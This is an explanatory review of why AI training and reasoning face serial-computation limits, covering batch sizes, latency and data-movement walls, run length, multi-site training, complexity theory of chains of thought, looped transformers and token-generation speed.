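Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results for very long runs in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training, and trained copies of each version for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The critical batch size, the largest that did about as well as smaller ones, was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues derived for a simpler training rule than the one language models use, underestimated it by several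 orders of magnitude.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch that started at 4.2 million tokens and doubled twice, as the critical size grew. This run took 43% fewer gradient steps than one that kept the starting batch size throughout, and its final loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). A run that used the largest batch from the start took 75% fewer steps and ended with a loss of 2.551. These differences in loss are small, and the small-batch run was slightly better at predicting correct answers to test questions. The experiment shows that developers can remove many steps with little effect on the model's performance, but it doesn't settle whether the critical size keeps growing with the data, as Zhang and colleagues found, or stops near 17 million tokens.

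Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, could also make larger batches useful. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, while a newer one called Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, compares them on models with up to 4 billion weights and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and the proportion of extra tokens didn't shrink even far beyond the critical batch size. *Muon* (2025) puts the saving at 10 to 15% of the tokens, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) also reports that Muon works better than AdamW with large batches.

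This modestly improves the trade-off between chips and time. It doesn't prove that Muon has a larger critical batch size, because a constant ratio could mean that both optimisers lose efficiency at the same rate.

### The latency wall

If batches can't grow without limit, a big enough run will need more gradient steps than there is time for. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation of the run size at which this happens. It assumes that a developer has unlimited chips and trains on about 20 tokens per weight, a rule from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla.

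1. A network with N weights needs 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, this takes 20N/B gradient steps.
2. Each layer has at least two matrix multiplications in a row. A step goes through all the layers forwards and then backwards, so it contains at least 4 × layers multiplications that have to happen in order. (The backward pass does more arithmetic than this, but the next layer doesn't have to wait for the rest.)
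3. Each multiplication takes at least a certain time, the latency, however many chips share it.

The whole run therefore takes at least (20N/B) × 4 × layers × latency. If it has to finish in time t, the largest possible network is

N ≤ t·B / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI uses a three-month run (about 7.9 million seconds), a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Each gradient step then takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion steps fit in the run. At 4 million tokens a step, that is 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for a network with about 365 trillion weights, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the training compute is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

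About half of the 9 microseconds comes from a measurement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices are, because starting and finishing the operation takes time. The rest is their allowance for communication between chips. When they wrote, typical multiplications in large training runs took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so these delays hardly mattered.

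The limit depends heavily on its assumptions because compute grows with the square of N. Halving the latency or doubling the batch size would raise the limit fourfold. With the 17-million-token batch that Merrill and colleagues measured, it would rise to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. In the most optimistic case that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, where batches grow much faster than the number of layers, it reaches 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would no longer be the obstacle. In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

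The formula limits the number of tokens more directly than the number of weights. Developers often train a smaller network on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller network is cheaper to run once trained. At 200 tokens per weight, the same 7.3 quadrillion tokens would train a network a tenth as large, and the wall would fall to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That much data may not be available, either. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training by 2030.

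### Where chips start to wait for data

Adding chips becomes inefficient long before a run reaches the latency wall. Dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each chip smaller matrices. Halving every side of the multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter, so below a certain size, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that size is about 900 by 900. Exchanging data between chips has a similar problem.

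Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs and searched for the best combination of parallel methods at each size. They counted a run as efficient if its utilisation was at least 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100s, runs stayed efficient up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100 did slightly better, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its ability to move data. Their model leaves out chip failures, so real runs could lose efficiency earlier.

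Past this point, more chips still speed up training. When moving data is the bottleneck, ten times as many chips might do about five times as much useful work. At the latency wall, extra chips would add no useful work.

Better hardware would help most if both bandwidth and latency improved, as these simulations of networks without experts show.

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
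| H100s with their usual connections | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The same, with the fast links inside servers extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of GPU performance, so the scenario in the last row is a long way off.

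Larger batches would be an easier way to raise this limit, since each copy of the network would have more work to do between exchanges. The 2 × 10²⁸ figure assumes that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. When Epoch AI instead used the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues had measured, it found that training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That result is a long extrapolation from models with at most 1.2 billion weights, and it would fail if the critical batch size levels off. Cost could be the tighter limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

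When Epoch AI published these estimates in 2024, it put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The efficiency limit was 400 times higher, and the latency wall 400,000 times higher. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the efficiency limit in around three years. At its own estimate of growth, 4 to 5 times a year, they would take about four years, reaching it between mid-2028 and early 2029. They would reach the latency wall four or five years after that. Developers now publish too little to check whether the largest runs are still growing this fast. If they have grown five times a year since those estimates, the largest would use around 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, still well below both limits.

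### How long a run can last

Compute at the latency wall grows with the square of training time, so training for nine months instead of three would raise it ninefold. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates a nine-month limit on their length, which would end that growth.

The limit exists because methods and chips keep improving while a run is under way. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a certain date and has to choose how early to start training. Starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T is worth

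T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that performance per dollar rises 1.35 times a year. Together they give a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is ln(4.05), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simple version gives the same figure as Epoch AI's median estimate, which has an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

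On current trends, the longest runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, it would grow about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

The limit also depends on how quickly the field is moving. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall to less than six months, leaving less time for sequential steps. Companies can reduce the trade-off by adding new chips to a run that has already started, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible, but changing the network's basic design usually means starting again.

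### Training at several sites

If runs can't last longer, developers can use more chips by spreading a run across several sites. They would do this mainly because one site may not have enough electricity, but the chips then have to exchange data over long distances. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. It also estimated that links between sites could carry 4 to 20 million gigabits a second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

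Data parallelism suits long distances best, because copies of the model need to communicate only once per gradient step. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which hardly matters when a step lasts several seconds. At the latency wall, a step lasts only 4.3 milliseconds, so a run that large would have to fit in one place or synchronise less often.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication optimization) is a method for synchronising less often. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the method. Each site starts with the same network and takes hundreds of ordinary gradient steps on its own data. The sites then share only the total change in their weights. The average of these changes is used to update a common network, from which every site starts again. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would communicate about a 500th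 as often as if they synchronised after every step. In published tests with up to eight copies, DiLoCo matched ordinary data parallelism at predicting text and tolerated delays of several seconds. Researchers have done less to test how the models perform on tasks after further training.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a version developed at Google that doesn't stop when one site fails. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. By comparison, each GPU in the Falcon-180B cluster had a 50-gigabit connection. The method used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data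 centre.

Those results make training over long distances look practical, although 12 billion weights is small for a frontier model. With DiLoCo, each site must still take its steps in order, and the changes from different sites combine less well the longer the sites work apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this loss of quality to less frequent communication.

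### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Reinforcement learning adds more serial work, because the model has to generate its attempts at problems one token at a time before it can learn from them. The standard, synchronous method waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, updates the weights, and then starts a new batch with the updated model. Each step therefore takes at least as long as generating the longest attempt, however many attempts run in parallel.

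Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. Most attempts in a batch take 5,000 tokens, but one takes 60,000. Nearly all the attempts finish within a minute, but the weight update can't start until the last one finishes nine minutes later. Twice as many GPUs could handle twice as many attempts, but they wouldn't remove the wait. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that extra GPUs shorten the weight updates but "only marginally mitigate" the delay from the longest attempts.

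*DORA* (2026) reports that generating the attempts takes 50 to 80% of the time in each training step, and *Seer* (2025) finds that waiting for the slowest attempts can take nearly half of the generation time. Generation can take an even larger share when the model has to use software tools and wait for their results. *PEARL* (2026) describes a software repair experiment with a model of 8 billion weights in which generation took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. Cutting off long attempts would save time, but the hard problems that produce them are often worth learning from.

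Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting by updating the weights as soon as enough attempts have finished, while longer ones continue. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model and are less suitable for improving the current one. *DARTS* (2026) warns that this can make training unstable and the final model worse. *Seer* reported in November 2025 that many developers still preferred synchronous training because it was more reliable, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most large systems remained synchronous.

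At least one major developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has switched to asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this is much more efficient. DeepSeek needed several tries to get it to work. Training measurements swung wildly when the system started new attempts a whole batch at a time. The system then stalled on the slowest attempts when it was changed to start a new problem each time all the attempts at an earlier one had finished.

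Asynchronous training keeps chips busy but doesn't make any single attempt faster, so the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If each attempt takes an hour and a skill takes 1,000 updates to learn, synchronous training needs at least six weeks. If each attempt takes a day, it needs 2.7 years. An asynchronous system could still update the model every hour, but the weights would change about 24 times during each day-long attempt. *Laminar* (2025) describes a one-update delay as the common choice, and finds that even with today's shorter tasks, this delay is too short to keep chips from waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

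## Do some problems need steps that must be taken in order?

How long a model's attempts have to be depends partly on the problem. Some calculations that look serial have a shortcut, such as adding a list of numbers in pairs instead of keeping a running total. Computer scientists have a theory of which problems allow such shortcuts, but nobody has proved its central assumption.

### Circuits and classes of problem

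Theorists describe a parallel computation as a circuit, a diagram of simple parts called gates. Each gate takes bits (ones and zeros) as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to the work of the computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its width is the number of gates that can operate at the same time.

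A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a general solution needs a series of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists study how fast the circuits' size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which isn't polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

| Class | Size | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
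| TC⁰ | polynomial | constant | adding up n numbers |
| TC | polynomial | at most a fixed power of log n | tracking five cups through n shuffles |
| P | polynomial | polynomial | finding the output of a circuit with n gates |

Each class contains the one above it. P consists of the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The circuits for TC⁰ and TC may use majority gates, which take any number of inputs and give 1 if more than half of them are 1. Circuits can count with these gates, so they can add up n numbers in constant depth.

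For a million inputs, log n is about 20, so a problem in TC might need a depth of 20 or 400, times some constant. A problem in P might need millions of steps in a row. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC.

Most theorists believe that some problems in P are inherently serial, and the circuit value problem is the main reason. The task is to compute the output of a given circuit on given inputs, and the obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Every problem in P translates easily into this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Many other problems have the same property, called P-completeness, and after decades of work nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of them. But nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, or even that P is larger than TC⁰.

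### Rule 110

Liu and colleagues illustrate inherent seriality with Rule 110, which takes a row of black and white cells and produces a new row beneath it. A cell turns white if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white. Otherwise it turns black. A parallel machine can compute all the cells in a row at once, but it needs the row above first. To find the colour of one cell a thousand rows down, it would compute about a million cells in a thousand steps.

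Some rules of this kind have a shortcut. Suppose instead that a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. A cell 1,024 rows down then depends on only two cells in the first row, 1,024 places to its left and right, so a computer can find its colour without working out the rows in between.

Rule 110 almost certainly has no such shortcut. With a suitable first row, it can run any computer program with only a polynomial slowdown, so a method for skipping ahead from every possible first row would speed up every program. Extra width can replace depth here, in the form of a lookup table, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number of rows skipped. A cell ten rows down depends on 21 cells in the first row, which have about 2 million possible combinations. A cell a hundred rows down depends on 201 cells, and its table would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ entries.

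### What a transformer can do in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has to answer after a single pass. They assume that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to identify any position in the text. Each layer adds, multiplies and compares these short numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do at constant depth. Since the number of layers is also constant, the total depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical network would use.

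If TC⁰ is smaller than P, such a transformer can't always work out what follows from a list of if-then rules once the list is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that state-space models such as Mamba also stay within TC⁰ in one pass. Older recurrent networks can go beyond TC⁰ because each update depends on the one before, which also made them slow to train.

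The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A network with dozens of layers may still handle every input short enough to come up in practice, and Merrill and Sabharwal say their result doesn't rule this out.

The limit can still show up in small tests. Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and asks where they end up. Any two consecutive shuffles can be combined into one, so a computer could merge pairs in parallel and finish in about log n rounds. The problem isn't inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition, but theorists believe it lies outside TC⁰ because the number of rounds has to grow at least a little with n. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this problem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Transformers that had to answer directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than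 guessing among five positions.

### What a chain of thought adds

Some networks in the same experiment wrote down the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle, and these did well. To test whether this was only because the intermediate arrangements gave them more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same arrangements without being able to read them back. Those networks still failed on longer sequences, so the benefit came from using each written result in the next step.

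Their proof uses the same idea to show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the earlier text, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the new token records it. Later passes can read the value from that token, so no single pass has to be deep. This also explains an earlier finding that models did no better when they wrote a row of dots before answering, since the dots don't record any intermediate results.

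*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much chains of thought of different lengths add to what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens.

| Length of chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more, and only problems that need very little memory |
| about n | any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
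| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The last two rows also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the network's design. A chain of polynomial length can also be very long. One of their examples, checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way links, needs a chain whose length is proportional to n². For an input of 10,000 tokens, that could mean 100 million tokens of reasoning.

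### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues build on this theory to make a broader claim, which they call the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They claim that for many important problems in machine learning, more parallel computation alone isn't enough, and progress requires more serial computation. They apply the hypothesis to cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical questions.

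The argument about moving bodies resembles the one about Rule 110. Ideal billiard balls can form a computer, with collisions acting as gates, so a method that could predict exactly how any arrangement of balls would move could also run any program. For decisions, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096, even though it had about a hundredth as many weights between its hidden layers.

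The paper's main new theorem concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many rounds. It shows that if the network doing each round is limited to TC⁰, so is the whole process, even with infinitely many rounds and even though each round needs the result of the last. The error falls in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of rounds and d measures the complexity of the output. For a fixed d, a fixed number of rounds therefore gets close enough to the final result, and a fixed number of shallow passes through the network is still a shallow computation. In practice, one image generator stopped improving after about 300 rounds, and a text model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

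The theorem covers only outputs that don't grow with the problem. It might not apply to a diffusion model that refines a whole passage and writes longer passages for harder problems. Liu and colleagues concede this, but they see little sign so far that such models gain much from more rounds of refinement.

They conclude that the field also needs processors with higher clock rates, lower latency and less delay from moving data. Heat has limited clock rates for two decades, so reducing the delays is probably more realistic than raising clock rates.

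### How far the theory reaches

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their argument. First, the theory deals with worst cases, so a problem can be inherently serial in general while most of the examples people care about have parallel solutions. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, nobody can predict where each molecule in a room will be in a minute, but a simple formula gives the air pressure.

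Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always avoid the need for serial computation. Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which even a nearly optimal choice requires it. But they designed these problems for the proof, and it isn't clear how often real decisions resemble them.

Their case is weakest for mathematical questions. They point out that school word problems form a graph of calculations that depend on each other, like the gates in a circuit. But the circuit value problem is hard because its circuits can be arbitrarily deep, whereas a typical school problem takes fewer than ten steps, and modern transformers have dozens of layers. It clearly helps to write out the steps of such problems, but the theorems don't show that this is necessary.

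For the hardest problems, the main obstacle may be the total amount of work rather than depth. If a problem lies outside P, that work can grow exponentially, and a faster serial processor would help little more than a parallel one. The theory also applies only to networks that have already been trained. Liu and colleagues tried to prove similar results about training but couldn't.

### The brain's hundred steps

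The brain is one reason to think that shallow, parallel computation can do a great deal. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, millions of times longer than a modern processor's clock cycle, yet people can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that, at 5 milliseconds a step, this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Researchers call this limit the hundred-step rule. The brain must therefore use many neurons at once to do such tasks.

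Artificial networks seem to support this. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with only eight layers. A 32-layer transformer does about six sequential matrix multiplications per layer, or about 200 per token, which is similar to the number of steps Feldman and Ballard allowed for recognizing something.

But recognising a face is one of the quickest things a brain does. At 5 milliseconds a step, a person has time for 12,000 steps in a minute of long division and 720,000 in an hour spent on a proof. People also write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a model does with a chain of thought. The hundred-step rule therefore gives no reason to expect a hundred steps to be enough for mathematics or planning.

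A problem can take long deliberation even if its steps don't have to come in order. A mathematician might try ten approaches in an hour because she can think about only one at a time. If the approaches are independent, ten mathematicians could try them together in a tenth of the time. Developers can test directly whether a language model needs sequential steps by comparing one long chain of reasoning with many short ones that use the same total number of tokens.

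### Longer chains or more attempts

When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote. Suppose each of 15 attempts is right 40% of the time. The vote will pick the right answer more than 99% of the time if the wrong answers are all different, but only 21% of the time if they are all the same, which is worse than a single attempt. And if the problem takes 20,000 tokens of steps that each depend on the one before, 4,000-token attempts will usually fail, however many the model makes.

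In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues lengthened a model's chain of reasoning with a method called budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait", and the model continued. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was about two. They report that budget forcing also improved results more than majority voting did.

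*L1* (2025) gives broader evidence for longer chains, using models trained to keep their reasoning to a set length, such as 1,024 or 3,600 tokens. Liu and colleagues report that, at the same total number of tokens, majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain on four sets of mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Voting still improved some results by more than 10%.

Chain of thought has the clearest advantage when a model must carry out many steps over many turns without losing its place. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3, a Google model, on such a task. It compared writing a chain of thought at each turn with taking a majority vote over direct answers, using enough answers to match the chain of thought's average token count. Voting helped only slightly and performed far worse than the chain of thought.

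*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) collected 128 answers to each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, allowing up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. With very long chains of reasoning, the model reliably solved several problems that it rarely solved with short chains. Voting among short attempts couldn't have solved these problems reliably, since the right answer would seldom have been the most common. Other problems didn't benefit from the extra length.

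Other studies find that long chains can reduce accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, also used the word "Wait" to extend reasoning, in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, majority voting among independent attempts was up to 22% more accurate than a single extended chain. The researchers also found that forcing a model to continue made its final answers more varied.

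This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue after it is ready to answer. It is weaker evidence about models that have learned to use long chains, or about problems that need them. In the falling part of the curve, the models wrote about 15 times as much as they needed for their best result.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared answers of different lengths to the same question and found that correct ones were often shorter. In longer answers, the model tried to correct itself more often, and these attempts often made the answer worse. On AIME, favouring short solutions in a vote among 16 did better than an ordinary majority vote. But mistakes may cause some of the extra length, because a model that goes wrong early has more to correct.

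*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports that majority voting beat repeated revision, and several more complicated methods, on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers ran the revision method only once to save money.

### What equal budgets leave out

Two methods can use the same number of tokens but different amounts of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that tokens in a long chain take more computation because attention scales quadratically with length. One chain of 64,000 tokens needs 16 times as much attention arithmetic as 16 chains of 4,000 tokens, so comparisons at equal token counts, such as L1's, make the long chain look more efficient than it is. The Markovian Thinker's method avoids much of this extra computation by splitting the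 reasoning into chunks and carrying only a short piece of text from one chunk to the next, though the steps must still come in order.

Parallel attempts can also save time. *ParaThinker* (2025) found that a model with 1.5 billion weights, running on one GPU, wrote 16 chains together in less than twice the time it took to write one. The paper recommends parallel chains partly because a single chain can commit early to a bad approach and never recover. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip most of their reasoning and make many short attempts in parallel. This gave better accuracy than one full chain of thought, with a much shorter wait.

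The hard part is picking the right attempt. In one of that study's comparisons on AIME 2024, with chains limited to 3,500 tokens, at least one attempt was right for 73% of the problems, but majority voting chose a right answer for only 43%, and the best selection method tested did so for 47%. Choosing between programs is easier because a computer can run them against tests.

Long chains and parallel attempts also work well together. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trained a model for programming contests and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of chain length. But when chains averaged 100,000 tokens, one step of reinforcement learning took about four hours on 256 A100 GPUs. The researchers then had the model work on several independent solutions, checking and revising each over several rounds. This used more than ten times as many tokens as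 a single chain could during training.

*Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that accuracy on a fixed budget varied substantially with how the researchers divided it between the number of chains and their length. In *HeavySkill* (2026), the model reads its parallel attempts and reasons about them step by step before answering. This often beat majority voting.

These results favour a longer chain when the steps depend on each other, short attempts rarely reach the answer, and the model has been trained to use the extra length. More attempts are better when one attempt is often right, the mistakes differ, or the user can't wait. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a problem is inherently serial. A model may need a long chain because it hasn't learned the parallel method, just as someone who adds with a running total may not know about adding in pairs.

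### Repeating layers instead of writing more

A chain of thought isn't the only way to give a transformer more steps in order. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, sends the text through the same group of layers many times before it writes the next token. If p layers come before the loop, k layers repeat d times and l layers come after, the depth is

p + k·d + l

According to *LoopCD* (2026), a model called Huginn has two layers before its loop, four inside it and two after, and normally runs the loop 32 times. It is therefore 132 layers deep but stores only eight layers of weights. All the tokens in a text can go through each pass of the loop together, so training stays parallel along the text, unlike in an RNN.

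In theory, one loop can do more than one step of a chain of thought, because it updates every position while a step adds only one token. With suitable weights, about 20 loops could add a million numbers by repeatedly summing pairs, whereas a chain keeping a running total would need about a million steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of steps. But chains can be much longer, and a 32-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 32,000 layers in a row.

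Looped models have shown promising results so far. *RecurTrace* (2026) cites work showing that a small looped block can rival a much deeper network on reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens, improves on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops. With that many loops, it does as much arithmetic per token as a model with 50 billion weights, though it may not perform as well.

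*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) argues that looping requires no specially prepared examples of reasoning and uses less memory than a long chain of thought. Looping still uses more memory than a single pass, because a standard implementation stores separate attention keys and values for every loop. The number of loops can be changed after training, but *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) notes that deep networks with shared weights tend to be unstable to train.

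Looping doesn't avoid the delay of sequential steps either. As *LoopCoder-v2* points out, every loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so 32 loops take about 32 times as long as one. The model has to repeat all the loops for every token it writes.

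## What sets how fast a model can produce its answer?

Every extra token of reasoning adds to the user's wait, because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes two phases in producing an answer. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, using large matrix multiplications like those in training. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer, and each new token needs its own pass through all the layers. Because each pass handles only one token, the chip does very little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory.

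The speed at which one user receives tokens is different from a chip's total output. If each pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token per user, a user gets 50 tokens a second. If the same pass serves 100 users, the chip produces 5,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets 50. Companies quote both figures in tokens per second, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### Brains, clocks and thinking speed

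Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest GPU for machine learning, explains the mistake people sometimes make when they conclude from clock speeds that AI must think millions of times faster than humans. A GPU's clock completes about a billion cycles a second, while synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second.

Useful work on a GPU takes many cycles. On an A100, fetching a number takes about 30 cycles from the nearest cache and 200 to 350 from the next. A matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic units takes about 100 microseconds.

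Erdil assumed a language model with about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in a row. The time for each token is then

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

which gives 50 tokens a second. In the discussion below the post, he put this at about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly. That is a 20-fold advantage, whereas computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers.

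Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models thought faster than humans, although they could do far more in parallel. This goes too far even on his own figures, since 200 multiplications in 20 milliseconds is 10,000 sequential steps a second, while the 5 milliseconds per step that Feldman and Ballard allowed for neurons gives 200. The ratio of 50 is only rough because the steps aren't equivalent, but it is far below the ratio in the millions that comparing clock rates would give.

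An engineer who works on AI chips replied that dedicated hardware could come much closer to the ratio of clock rates. With a separate arithmetic unit for every connection in the network, it might run a million times faster than a brain. For a network with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil objected that a chip with 10¹⁵ units would cover about two square kilometres, and light would take so long to cross it that its clock couldn't run much above 300 kilohertz. The engineer answered that the hardware could be split into thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock. Erdil pointed out that signals would still have to travel between the chips, so the effect on the time per token would be similar.

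Faster systems soon passed 50 tokens a second. In April 2024, Groq, which designed chips for running language models, reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured its service at 284 tokens a second on Llama 3 70B. The assumption that every multiplication has to use the chip efficiently no longer held. An operator can run much smaller multiplications and leave most of the arithmetic units idle if fast answers are worth the cost. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second.

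### The memory limit

A large model on an ordinary GPU can't reach that speed, because the chip also has to fetch the weights. For each token, it reads every weight that the network uses, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second from its main memory, and it has to read all the weights for each token, so it can generate at most 3,350/70, or about 48, tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes about 140 billion FLOP, which the chip could do in 0.07 milliseconds at its peak rate. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The limit of 48 tokens a second is close to Erdil's 50 only by coincidence, since he assumed that the arithmetic units were busy.

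Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers would halve the bytes and double the limit. A mixture-of-experts network also reads less, because it uses only a few of its experts for each token. Long texts add to the bytes read, because attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the system keeps in memory as the KV cache and reads again for every new token. If a model with 80 layers stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each layer, the cache for a 100,000-token text occupies 33 gigabytes, almost half as much as the weights.

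Tensor parallelism can raise the limit, because each chip reads only its share of every matrix. Eight H100s can together read 26,800 gigabytes a second, enough for 383 tokens a second. But the chips have to combine their results, typically twice in each layer. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. The 160 exchanges then add 1.6 milliseconds to every token.

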